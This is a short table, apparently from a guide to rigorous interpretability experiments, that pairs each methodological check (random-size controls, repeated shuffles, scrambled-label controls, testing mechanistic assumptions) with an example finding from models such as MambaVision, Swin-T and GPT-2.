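| The size of each change, and the effect of unrelated changes of that size | In the smallest MambaVision model, shuffled disturbances did as much damage as removing a block |
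| Uncertainty across both inputs and random controls | One block's apparent effect in Swin-T fell from 1.65 to 0.32 points when Kousar and Zia used ten shuffles instead of one |
| A control without the variable's identity | Scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect that Eftekharizadeh measured |
| The assumptions that link the effect to the mechanism, and a test of at least one | A direction in a GPT-2 MLP changed the output although exchanging the whole MLP activation didn't have that effect |
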